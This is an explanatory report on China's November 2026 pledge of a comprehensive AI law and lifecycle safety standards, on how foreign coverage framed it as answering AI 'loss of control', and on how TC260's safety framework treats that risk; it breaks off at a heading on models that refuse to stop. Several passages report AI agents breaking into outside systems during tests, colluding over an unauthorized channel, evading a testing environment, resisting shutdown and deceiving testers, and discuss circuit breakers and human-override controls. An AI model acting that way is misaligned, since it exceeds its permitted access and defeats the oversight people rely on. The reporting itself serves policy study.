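# Loss of control in China's November 2026 push for AI safety legislation

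## What did China announce on 3 November 2026, and what does "loss of control" mean?

On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, told a press conference in Beijing that the government would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law on artificial intelligence (AI). The official also promised safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. China governs AI through general internet laws, rules for particular products and a growing number of technical standards, but has no single AI statute. Foreign press reports linked the announcement to the fear that powerful AI could escape human control.

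Translators usually render the Chinese word 失控 (shīkòng) as "loss of control". In the sense that matters most for AI safety, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Chinese texts also use the word for a software agent that misbehaves during a task, and for a government that has failed to keep a new technology under control. Whether the November announcement related to loss of control depends on what the official said and which of these meanings the reader has in mind.

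### The press conference

The briefing opened an NDRC series on the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030. In the National Business Daily report *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, 周 (Zhou, 2026) lists the themes of the series: new sources of growth, supports for development, a firm base for security, living standards, and the Belt and Road programme of investment abroad. The AI announcement came in the session on growth, although the series has a separate session on security. This may suggest that planners see AI more as a matter of growth than of security, but it is weak evidence, because "security" in a Chinese plan usually covers grain, energy and supply chains.

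*国家发展改革委举行奋进“十五五”系列新闻发布会 介绍培育壮大新动能有关情况* (2026), on the finance site 中金在线 (CNFOL), names the NDRC spokesperson Li Chao as host of the press conference and lists officials for regional development, innovation and data. They spoke about the marine economy, digital infrastructure and new industries. One of them forecast that the "emerging pillar industries" would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by the end of the 15th Five-Year Plan.

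魏 and 邹 (Wei and Zou, 2026) mention the AI law in part of one sentence of *国家发展改革委新闻发布会聚焦培育壮大新动能*, the summary by the state news agency Xinhua. The mention follows a passage on the "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI across the economy and will begin with settings such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. The next topic is the world AI cooperation organisation that China is setting up, which 38 countries have joined as founding members.

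Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department of innovation and high-tech development, was the speaker on AI. Wang gave one answer on domestic safety and another on international cooperation. The domestic question, as Zhou prints it, was how China would balance development with safety. It mentioned new risks such as "algorithm safety and ethical norms", but not machines escaping control.

### What Wang promised

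北京日报 (Beijing Daily) published the fullest text of the domestic answer in *国家发展改革委：加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法，明确合规边界* (2026). Zhou's version matches it almost word for word, so the two papers very likely worked from the same script or recording. Wang said society broadly agrees that AI brings both opportunities and risks. Wang added that China would give development and safety equal weight and build safety into research, use and governance. Wang then set out four areas of work: rules, supervision, shared responsibility and social effects.

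Wang made two legislative promises under rules, as 财新网 (Caixin) reports in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). First, the government will sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. This would supply what Wang called the "four beams and eight pillars" of AI law, a stock phrase for the load-bearing frame of a house. Second, it will improve legislation on the inputs that all AI depends on (data, computing power and algorithms) and on key uses.

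The umbrella law would presumably set general duties and determine who enforces them, while the narrower legislation could be several separate acts or amendments to existing ones. Wang used the verb 保障 (bǎozhàng), which means to guarantee or secure, for data, computing power and algorithms, so legislation on these may do as much to keep developers supplied as to restrict them. Wang used the verb for "regulate" only with the key uses.

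In the same sentence, Wang promised to establish "safety standards and ethical norms" that cover the "full lifecycle" of AI, meaning all stages from data and training through deployment and operation to withdrawal. "Full lifecycle" describes these standards and norms, not the comprehensive law, though a future law could also cover every stage.

The word translated as "safety" is also ambiguous, because 安全 (ānquán) means both safety and security. Wang's "safety standards" could therefore cover protection against hackers, unpredictable model behavior, or both. English translators have to pick one word, and either sounds narrower than the original.

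The rest of the answer was mostly about making regulation bearable for companies and cushioning its subjects against AI's effects. Beijing Daily reports these commitments:

- Regulators will set "reasonable" transition periods for new policies and make their requirements predictable. They will also offer guidance by sector, with assessment and certification services to lower the cost of compliance.
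- The state will support regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where firms test products under relaxed rules. Each will need procedures for application, testing, use and exit, and a plan prepared in advance to absorb risks.
- The government will "push" developers and operators to take risk management seriously, to disclose safety risks promptly, and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.
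- Because AI changes fast, officials will periodically review how the rules work in practice and change the parts that no longer fit.
- For people who fear losing their jobs to AI, the authorities will strengthen monitoring and early warning and adapt social insurance to new patterns of work, with a basic safety net underneath.

The disclosure item comes closest to what an AI safety specialist would look for, but it is softly worded, since "push" (推动, tuīdòng) expresses encouragement. Wang gave no deadline for reporting, no threshold for what counts as an incident and no penalty for failing to report. A later rule could add all three, but the November text does not commit anyone to writing one.

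Wang was more specific about harms to individuals, naming algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of personal data, addiction and emotional dependence on AI. Wang singled out minors and the elderly for protection and promised better technical means of tracing people who misuse AI. Wang's answer did not cover testing models for dangerous abilities before release, keeping a human able to interrupt a system, or AI that resists correction.

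Wang's answer on international cooperation came closer to those worries. According to 新浪财经 (Sina Finance), in *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world during the year, and that a Chinese-built large model had recently helped respond to a sudden international security incident, with fairly good results. The report does not identify the model or the incident. Wang concluded that no company, industry or country can handle AI safety alone, and called for countries to coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response.

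That is largely cybersecurity vocabulary. Wang cited the incidents as a reason for countries to work together, not as the reason for a new law. In 姜 (Jiang, 2026), *佳话现场丨“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰*, the website of China's national radio printed parts of both answers under one heading and left the incidents out. The incidents may still have been part of the motive for legislating, but Wang did not make that link in the published remarks.

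The word 失控 ("loss of control") is also absent from Beijing Daily's and Zhou's texts of the domestic answer, and from Sina Finance's and Jiang's accounts of the international answer. So is 可控 (kěkòng), "controllable", the usual policy word for AI that stays within set limits. These are newspaper texts and extracts, not an official transcript, so they show only what the Chinese press printed of Wang's remarks. Still, two papers published the domestic answer at length, and reporters tend not to cut a phrase as striking as "loss of control".

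### Laws, standards and frameworks

How much the announcement could bind anyone depends on which kind of document follows. He Bo, who directs the internet law centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, describes the upper levels of China's legal hierarchy in an interview with 袁 and 赵 (Yuan and Zhao, 2026), *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发！专访中国信通院何波*. National laws rank highest, followed by administrative regulations, departmental rules and local regulations. Technical standards and policy frameworks are outside this hierarchy and have legal force only when a law, regulation or rule gives it to them.

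| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | An example that touches AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding throughout the country; overrides everything below | Cybersecurity Law; Data Security Law; Personal Information Protection Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the cabinet | Binding, within the limits of the laws | Regulations on network data security, in force since 2025 |
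| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, often jointly | Binding, but narrower in reach | Interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 |
| National standard | The national standards authority, on drafts from committees such as TC260 | Mandatory for a minority; otherwise voluntary unless a law, rule or contract calls on it | Mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, 2025 |
| Framework | TC260 | None of its own | AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 |

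A statute can create offences, grant powers to a regulator and give injured people a claim in court. A standard specifies how to carry out a test, what to record or which result counts as a pass. A committee can revise a standard quickly because it doesn't need a vote in the legislature, and a regulator can then treat compliance as evidence that a firm has met a vaguer legal duty. If there is no such duty, a company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law, and ethical norms are even less binding.

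The government can therefore deliver the "full lifecycle" part of Wang's promise well before any AI law exists, and to some extent it already has. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫 Yan, 2026) reports that figure from Xin Guobin, a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, who gave it in August 2026. Xin added that several cities were trying out ethics reviews for AI. The number of standards shows that Wang was extending a programme already under way, but it tells us little about how demanding the standards are, and less about whether any of them would catch a system that evades its operators.

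### Who writes the rules

The NDRC cannot pass a law, and announcing one does not make it binding. It drafts the five-year plans and coordinates industrial policy across the ministries, so it has a say in what an AI law would cost industry and an interest in keeping that cost down. The wording about transition periods and cheaper compliance fits that role.

Several other bodies hold power over AI. The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature, and its Standing Committee does most of the lawmaking between the annual full sessions. The State Council submits many of the bills after the Ministry of Justice reviews the drafts. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the writing of most AI rules so far, including the 2023 measures on generative AI, which it issued with six other departments. The national technical committee on cybersecurity standards,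 known as TC260, writes standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC guidance. The industry ministry oversees manufacturers and telecoms firms and has its own standards committees.

An AI bill would therefore have to pass through ministries with different priorities before it reached the legislature. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill three times before voting, and usually publishes drafts for comment. On 3 November Wang did not announce a draft, a submission date or a lead drafter.

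### A promise made several times

The government had already made this promise in March 2026, when justice minister He Rong told reporters during the annual session of the NPC that it would speed up its study of legislation on AI and other fields that year. Studying legislation is an early stage, and the minister did not say that a bill would follow within the year. Caixin presents the November statement as a new development in AI legislation, but notes that China still has no dedicated national law.

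By summer the language was firmer. An interview with two legal scholars, published by China Daily on 5 July as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), started from the premise that China intended to accelerate AI legislation. Two days later, Wang Ruomeng presented five lines of work for the AI industry under the new plan in Shanghai. The report in 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily), *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路 强化模型、算力、数据等关键技术攻关* (2026), listed independent innovation first, with a push on models, computing power and data.

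The NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, made the clearest commitment on 31 July. 证券时报 (Securities Times), in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, quotes him promising to speed up the legislative process for "the AI law", a named statute. The setting was again economic. Jiang spoke of Chinese open models with around a trillion parameters and of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He mentioned the law last, as part of balancing development and safety.

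Jiang said at the same briefing that he wanted a system for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, and insisted that people must lead the development of AI, according to IT之家 (the technology site IThome) in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Wang did not repeat this in November. The NDRC's July statement is closer to the idea of human control than its November one, although the November one drew the headlines about it.

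The statements changed little between July and November. July's "AI law" became "basic, comprehensive legislation", which describes the type of law and is not a title. Most readers think both phrases refer to the same statute, and they are probably right, but the later phrase gives the drafters more room. The timeline did not get tighter either. Wang spoke of work to be done "in the 15th Five-Year Plan period", which would include a law passed in 2030. Legal scholars have also circulated their own proposals, which have no official standing.

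He Bo, who is close to the government, does not think a new statute is the urgent part. In the interview with Yuan and Zhao, he argued that the basic legal framework already exists and that the hard part is getting companies to follow it, which would prevent many of the problems. He also doubted that lawmakers can write precise rules for a technology that is still changing. The periodic reviews in Wang's answer are one response to that doubt, but they do less to improve compliance, since revising a rule regularly does not help if nobody enforces it.

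### Three meanings of 失控

The closest thing to a standard international definition of loss of control comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025. The report describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system that does something its owner forbade does not meet this definition if the owner can switch it off and repair the damage.

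Chinese usage is looser. In its mildest sense, 失控 ("loss of control") means that an AI agent has gone beyond what its operator permitted. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps and uses tools with little human direction. *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀* (凤凰网 (Phoenix), 2026) uses the word for an OpenAI model that broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The model had plainly escaped the limits of its test, but people could still shut it down, investigate and change the set-up. Other writers use different words for much the same behaviour, such as "acting on its own initiative" in the headline of the interview with He Bo.

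At the other extreme, 失控 means that AI itself has escaped human control, as in the international definition. At a press conference on 1 September 2026, the CAC official Wang Lihong listed five kinds of AI risk. 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reports in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* that the second was that leaps in models' abilities are overturning the traditional approach to safety and that "extreme loss-of-control risk" is appearing. Wang did not define the term in that list, but the word "extreme" and the stated cause both suggest something more than a misconfigured agent, and the list included misuse and fast-changing applications as separate risks.

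The main AI regulator made this statement two months before the NDRC briefing. It had already used 失控 (loss of control) in public for the most serious version of the problem, so Wang Ruomeng had no taboo to avoid in November. The NDRC more likely left the term out because it was presenting a plan for growth, and it answered a question about algorithms and ethics with the harms and remedies that belong to that subject.

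In a third usage, the state loses control of how a technology spreads or what it does to society, rather than of the machine itself. 王 (Wang Jing, 2026), in *沙盒监管”、触发式监管*, an article in the official magazine Banyuetan, complains of a trap in which strict regulation stifles an industry and loose regulation leads to 失控 (loss of control). The article applies this to biotechnology and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis as well as to AI. The worry is that a market will grow faster than officials can supervise it, and sandboxes are among the remedies Wang discusses.

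Much of what the NDRC promised addresses that last worry. Clear boundaries for compliance, sandboxes with exit rules, traceable deepfakes and early warning of job losses all help a government keep control of a fast-moving industry. Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities would also help with agents that overstep their permissions. Wang Ruomeng's answer included no specific measure for AI that has escaped human control altogether, although the lifecycle standards could one day contain some.

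The meanings are easy to confuse because a story about one leads naturally into another. Within a few lines, the Phoenix article moves from the Hugging Face break-in to the question of how to keep increasingly powerful AI under human control, then presents China's new rules as the answer.

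## Why did foreign coverage present the rules as a response to loss of control?

Wang's printed remarks covered a promised law, lifecycle standards and a list of everyday harms. Reporters added the fear of AI escaping human control. The same afternoon, Phoenix published an article that it presented as American coverage of the announcement. Most of the article's sentences can be traced to a speaker.

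### Whose words are in the Phoenix article

Phoenix's AI research unit posted the piece at 15:09 on 3 November. The headline on the page translates as "US media: China is fitting a 'safety valve' to runaway AI". The title Phoenix supplied to search engines leaves out the American source and adds that Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads. The table follows the order of the article.

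| Passage, in paraphrase | Source that Phoenix gives |
|---|---|
| Silicon Valley keeps raising alarms about AI "loss of control", and China has chosen to act | None |
| Observers consider the plan one of the world's most comprehensive AI safety frameworks | None; the observers have no names |
| China is fitting a "safety valve" to runaway AI and giving the world an example of development with safety | Bloomberg |
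| The government will speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the full lifecycle | Wang, in quotation marks |
| The rules will cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which compete with OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| An OpenAI model went "out of control" in a test and broke into Hugging Face | Associated Press, on a disclosure by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems three times | Anthropic |
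| Keeping ever more powerful AI in human hands is a test for the whole world, and China's plan is its answer | None |
| Companies will get transition periods and sandboxes, and must disclose risks | Wang |
| No company, industry or country can handle AI safety alone | Wang, in quotation marks |

The word 失控 (loss of control) appears twice, in reference to Silicon Valley's warnings and to the OpenAI model, and Phoenix does not attribute it to Wang. Phoenix itself claims that China is responding to the danger, under a subheading about why China is acting now. Wang's remarks are attributed by name, so a careful reader can separate them from the rest. But the opening paragraph moves from the alarms to the NDRC to Bloomberg in a few lines, and a hurried reader could mistake all of it for Bloomberg's view or the NDRC's.

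The framing also flatters China, because it shows American companies raising alarms, Beijing acting, and an American news agency approving. Later in the article, Phoenix reports that Chinese open models took 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. The article presents loss of control as something that happens to American models, and the new rules as evidence of Chinese competence.

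### Did the framing come from Bloomberg?

Phoenix credits Bloomberg with the safety valve and the praise for China's example, but not with the sentences about AI escaping human control. It may have taken more from an English-language report than it acknowledged. Its first quotation from Wang differs from the wording in Caixin and Beijing Daily. Phoenix omits the phrase "basic, comprehensive" and quotes Wang as supporting the development of data, computing power and algorithms, where the other two have him guaranteeing them. Translating a quotation into English and back often produces changes like these, but loose paraphrase would too.

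A second clue is *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which the news aggregator AiSeek compiled the next day from several reports. It repeats a description of the plan as among the most comprehensive efforts to guard against the possibility that increasingly capable AI could escape human control. It also names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as likely subjects of the rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic as their rivals. Phoenix lists the same companies in the same order, names the same rivals and uses much the same superlative to describe the plan, so both outlets probably drew on one English report.

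Bloomberg seems the most likely source of the loss-of-control sentence, but the evidence doesn't prove it. AiSeek cites a numbered but unnamed source for the sentence, and names Bloomberg only for the observation that the framework extends from development into use. AiSeek is also weak evidence, since the same page mixes in material on Chinese diplomacy in the Gulf. None of this shows that Korean or Vietnamese newspapers took the sentence from Bloomberg. Neither Phoenix nor AiSeek attributes the sentence to Wang. If a Bloomberg reporter wrote it, it was the reporter's description of the plan.

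It is easier to trace how a very similar framing spread in September. On 14 September, Reuters published a long explainer, which The Straits Times ran as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It started from a warning by researchers at Anthropic that powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Jucan's *China a făcut deja pregătiri inițiale pentru scenariul scăpării AI* (2026) appeared on the Romanian site HotNews 37 minutes after the Straits Times version, and its opening sentence is close to a translation of Reuters'. About three hours after the Straits Times version, bangkokbiznews published a Thai article, *จีนมองไปถึงวันที่เอไอหลุดการควบคุม เริ่มวางกฎตั้งแต่ปี 2567* (2026). Its headline describes China as looking ahead to the day AI slips out of control, and its summary covers the same Chinese documents and Anthropic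 warning.

Reuters had also included legislation in that story, reporting that Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's senior official for AI, had said at a UN meeting in August that the study of a wider set of AI laws was speeding up. The remark appears under a subheading about President Xi Jinping putting human control at the centre of policy. So seven weeks before Wang spoke, editors who subscribe to Reuters had already received an account that presented an AI law as part of the preparations for AI escaping control.

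The theme had also appeared in the Korean press. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published in The Korea Times on 6 October, Thorbecke (2026) argued that the United States and China should slow their race and open direct channels for sharing safety information. The column had appeared on 1 October in the American newspaper Newsday, which identifies Thorbecke as a Bloomberg Opinion columnist covering technology in Asia. The idea was therefore in Bloomberg's opinion pages a month before the announcement, but an opinion column is poor evidence of how the news desk wrote in November.

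Vietnamese coverage from the summer was different. In July, Tuổi Trẻ's *Trung Quốc siết quản lý AI bằng bộ chuẩn đánh giá* (2026) presented a new Chinese set of safety tests for AI models as part of a general tightening, with regulators in the United States and Europe also increasing their oversight of generative AI.

### The same remarks as news about law, or about jobs

Caixin published its report late on the morning of 4 November, with a headline about China speeding up basic, comprehensive AI legislation. The story consists of Wang's legislative promises, almost in the official wording, and a reminder of the justice minister's promise in March. It does not mention Hugging Face, Silicon Valley or machines escaping control. The related stories include Caixin's own October report on a draft AI law proposed at Zhejiang University, which suggests that Caixin was writing for people who want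 to know when a bill is coming and what will be in it.

Nine days later, Caixin's editors (2026) focused on employment in an article for Japanese readers, *AIは仕事を奪う？ 中国政府も警戒モード*, on the business site Toyo Keizai Online. The headline asked whether AI will take people's jobs. They wrote that wariness of AI's effects on society and the economy was growing inside the Chinese government, above all over job losses, and they pointed to the NDRC department where Wang works. Zhou's report in National Business Daily also had a headline about AI replacing workers, though it printed Wang's domestic answer in full.

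The legal and employment stories are both based on promises Wang made. The escape story is not based on any such promise, at least in the domestic answer, where the law and the standards appear. Caixin's report of 4 November was more restrained, but it omitted Wang's mention of AI safety incidents, which are the best reason for taking the foreign framing seriously.

### The incidents of summer 2026

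In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

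Phoenix, following the Associated Press, wrote of OpenAI's "model" and a "major security incident". If anything, this was too mild, because hundreds of agents had worked together against an outside company, which is more disturbing than one program straying from its task. This helps explain why writers in several languages described the incident in terms of escape, though it doesn't meet the strict international definition of loss of control.

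Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that the setting was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic classed the behaviour as misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developer intended. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it saw no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Phoenix reported three cases in more than 141,000 evaluations, but that count was out of date by November.

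Human error contributed to Anthropic's cases, so they are weaker evidence of AI escaping its controls than a headline about "rogue" models would imply. Part of the remedy is to configure the tests better. But a model that continues after seeing signs that its targets are real is also flawed, and Anthropic did not blame the set-up alone.

### Was GLM-5.2 the Chinese model Wang mentioned?

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to investigate the July intrusion. The company said American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful for the forensic work, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese developers promote such models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence.

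The Chinese model that Wang said had helped in a recent security incident was probably GLM-5.2, though neither Z.AI nor the NDRC appears to have confirmed this. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, the incident crossed borders, and Reuters had publicised the episode in September. The match is imperfect because the incident happened in July, which was not very recent by November, and because Hugging Face used the model to analyse the intrusion, whereas Wang spoke more broadly of a response.

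If so, Wang did allude to an event that much of the press was calling a loss of control, and foreign reporters had more basis for their account than the domestic answer suggests. But Wang used the event to argue that countries should cooperate on warnings and emergency response, since Chinese technology had helped to clean up after American agents.

Other Chinese officials also treated powerful American models as an external threat. On 13 September, the day before the Reuters explainer, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in print that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, citing Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples. Fear of an adversary's AI can lead to similar calls for stronger security as fear of AI in general. A reporter summarising Chinese policy in a paragraph may not separate the two fears, which were also becoming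 harder to distinguish because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got round a British testing environment in August.

### What the coverage got right and what it added

Foreign reporters had good reason to think Beijing was concerned about loss of control. China's internet regulator had publicly named it as an extreme risk on 1 September. In July, Xi had told an AI conference that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and in the same speech he called for laws and regulations, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The translation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its choice of quotations is not neutral. But China's leader did mention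 legislation and loss of control in the same passage, less than four months before an official from the planning agency promised the legislation.

Diplomacy also encouraged this interpretation. Phoenix reports that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in September to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November, and to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A promise of safety rules in the first week of November was bound to look like part of that effort.

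Translation probably contributed to this framing as well. In English, "AI safety" names a research field much concerned with AI that its makers cannot control. The Chinese term 安全 (safety or security) is less strongly associated with that concern, and Wang used "safety standards" in an answer about compliance, discrimination and deepfakes. In an English article, a sentence about AI escaping human control can look like helpful background, but it changes what the standards appear to be for.

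The weakest part of the coverage is its claim that the summer's incidents led to the rules. The justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation in March, about four months before the intrusion into Hugging Face, and China's first safety framework to describe a loss-of-control scenario dates from September 2024. The incidents may have added urgency, but they cannot explain why China decided to write an AI law.

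Calling the plan one of the most comprehensive in the world was also premature. On 3 November the government had only a list of subjects it meant to cover, with no bill to compare with anyone else's. A plan can cover every stage from development to deployment without specifying what developers should test for or what must happen if a model fails. Reporters who wanted to show China preparing for AI that escapes control had better evidence in the frameworks and agent guidelines that Reuters had described in September, most of which came from the internet regulator, not the NDRC.

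## How has China's AI safety framework described loss of control since 2024?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the main official Chinese document on how AI might escape human control. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version every September since 2024. The first version covered loss of control in a single scenario about the future. The third, published seven weeks before the NDRC briefing, also describes models that have already refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside systems.

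The Reuters explainer that circulated in September covers only the first two versions of the framework. The Straits Times published it on 14 September, about two hours before the state news agency Xinhua posted its release notice for the third version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Anyone who used the explainer as background in November was therefore missing the latest version.

| Version | Scenario | Place in the document | Proposed response |
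|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | Ethical risks, within the application class | General emergency controls for AI in critical sectors |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same, after a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence | Derivative risks; a new principle; an appendix on trustworthy AI | Human final say at critical stages; circuit breakers and one-click control |
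| 3.0, September 2026 | Self-improving AI might outrun human prediction and control; some models already evade shutdown and deceive testers | Preface; principle 1.5; all three risk classes | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response; study of shared norms for catastrophic risks |

### 2024: a scenario among the ethical risks

TC260's Framework 1.0 does not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control. Most of these steps support one another. A system with its own money or computing power could run copies of itself, so switching off one machine would no longer stop it. Self-awareness is the exception, because a program could do the rest without any inner experience.

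Declining to rule something out is a weak claim, because it is consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in a million. TC260 did not give a probability.

The committee also put the scenario in an inconspicuous place. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says version 1.0 had two classes of risk, those inherent in the technology and those from its application. The scenario was in the application class, at the end of a short list of ethical risks. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), describes the entry as the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future.

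The item just before loss of control in that list was about social change. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes TC260's statement that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". The list described machines competing with humans for control in the same tone.

TC260 proposed a limited remedy, asking for efficient emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety. These controls would help when a system fails, but they were not designed for a system that resists its operators.

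AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, nevertheless credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That is fair compared with earlier Chinese policy, since Reuters identifies this as the first explicit scenario of its kind in China, but the text gives developers little guidance on what to do.

Foreign governments were part of the framework's intended audience. TC260 issued an English translation with the Chinese original. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reproduced the introduction in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The introduction presents the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and international organisations. A warning about humanity's future suits a diplomatic document, which is one reason not to give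 too much weight to the warning's first appearance.

### 2025: a sudden leap and a new principle

A year later, TC260 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might trigger the scenario, with AI then acquiring resources, replicating itself and seeking power. This makes the problem harder to manage, because testing a model before release reveals little about abilities that appear abruptly in the next one, and an early warning system needs some gradual sign to detect.

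The other addition was a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which put loss of control among the Framework's stated aims as well as in its list of risks. The CAC later published an expert's interpretation of this principle on its website. According to Reuters, the expert described the principle as a guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and referred to a scenario of AI "breaking loose". The interpretation is not policy, but its publication there shows that the CAC was content for Chinese companies and officials to understand 失控 (loss of control) in its most extreme sense.

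Version 2.0 also proposed more responses to loss of control. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and called for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations," TC260 proposed circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control, which lets an operator stop it with a single command.

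Both tools suit a system that has gone wrong but still responds to its controls. They work less well in TC260's own scenario, where the AI has copied itself elsewhere or is competing for control of the switch. Giving a human the final say is also a weak safeguard if the system can mislead that person about its actions. The proposals were a real advance on 2024, but they addressed the milder forms of loss of control better than the extreme one.

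The official English text of version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for a different danger, that terrorists might use AI systems to obtain the know-how behind missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data, which would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control. How often the phrase appears in the Framework is therefore a poor measure of concern about that risk.

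In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called version 2.0's treatment of extreme risks one of its most important updates because it brought existential dangers into policy. His examples were AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Hong also told China Daily that version 2.0 was a response to international "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". The two accounts are compatible, since Chinese experts may have both worried about extreme risks and wanted Chinese policy to resemble what other governments were writing.

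SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes how, in the same version, TC260 rewrote its safety guidelines to cover an AI system's full lifecycle, with technical recommendations for each stage. TC260 had therefore been organising its advice this way for more than a year when Wang Ruomeng promised "full lifecycle" standards in November 2026. Those standards could well draw on the framework, which discusses loss of control, although his printed remarks did not.

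### 2026: the preface and the fifth principle

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that over the past year AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, cyberattacks have become more automated, and online failures have increasingly spread to the physical world. It also says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can predict and control.

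Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build its own successors. TC260 states as fact that this tendency has appeared, but leaves open whether people will be able to keep up. In the 2024 scenario, even the first step was still in the future. The mechanism also differs from the "leap" of 2025 because officials could measure a trend that is already under way, for instance by asking how much of a laboratory's research its own models carry out, whereas a sudden jump would give them nothing similar to measure.

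"Attention and vigilance" is a mild response to such a prospect. The preface proposes no limit on self-improvement and no point at which a developer should stop.

TC260 kept principle 1.5, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. In its first sentence, TC260 now calls for action on "prominent risks such as agent behaviour going out of control". In the second, it calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. The second sentence follows Xi Jinping's July speech almost word for word, judging by MIRI's translation. The NDRC's Jiang Yi had used part of the same wording on 31 July.

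A leader's speech, and then a document issued under the main AI regulator, had therefore linked legislation to human control before Wang spoke in November. This doesn't prove that the comprehensive law will deal with loss of control, because principle 1.5 mentions laws in general and no particular bill.

The emphasis of the loss-of-control principle has also changed. The interpretation on the CAC's website in 2025 was about threats to human survival, while the 2026 text starts with misbehaving agents, the mildest of the common meanings of 失控. Human survival now appears in principle 1.1, where TC260 promises timely measures against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development". The introduction to the principles also says China should actively study shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

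That introduction also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing and defusing risks the "starting point and end point" of the work. The drafters evidently saw no conflict between the two, and they do not say which should take precedence if slowing a model's development were the only way to keep it under control.

### Models that refuse to stop

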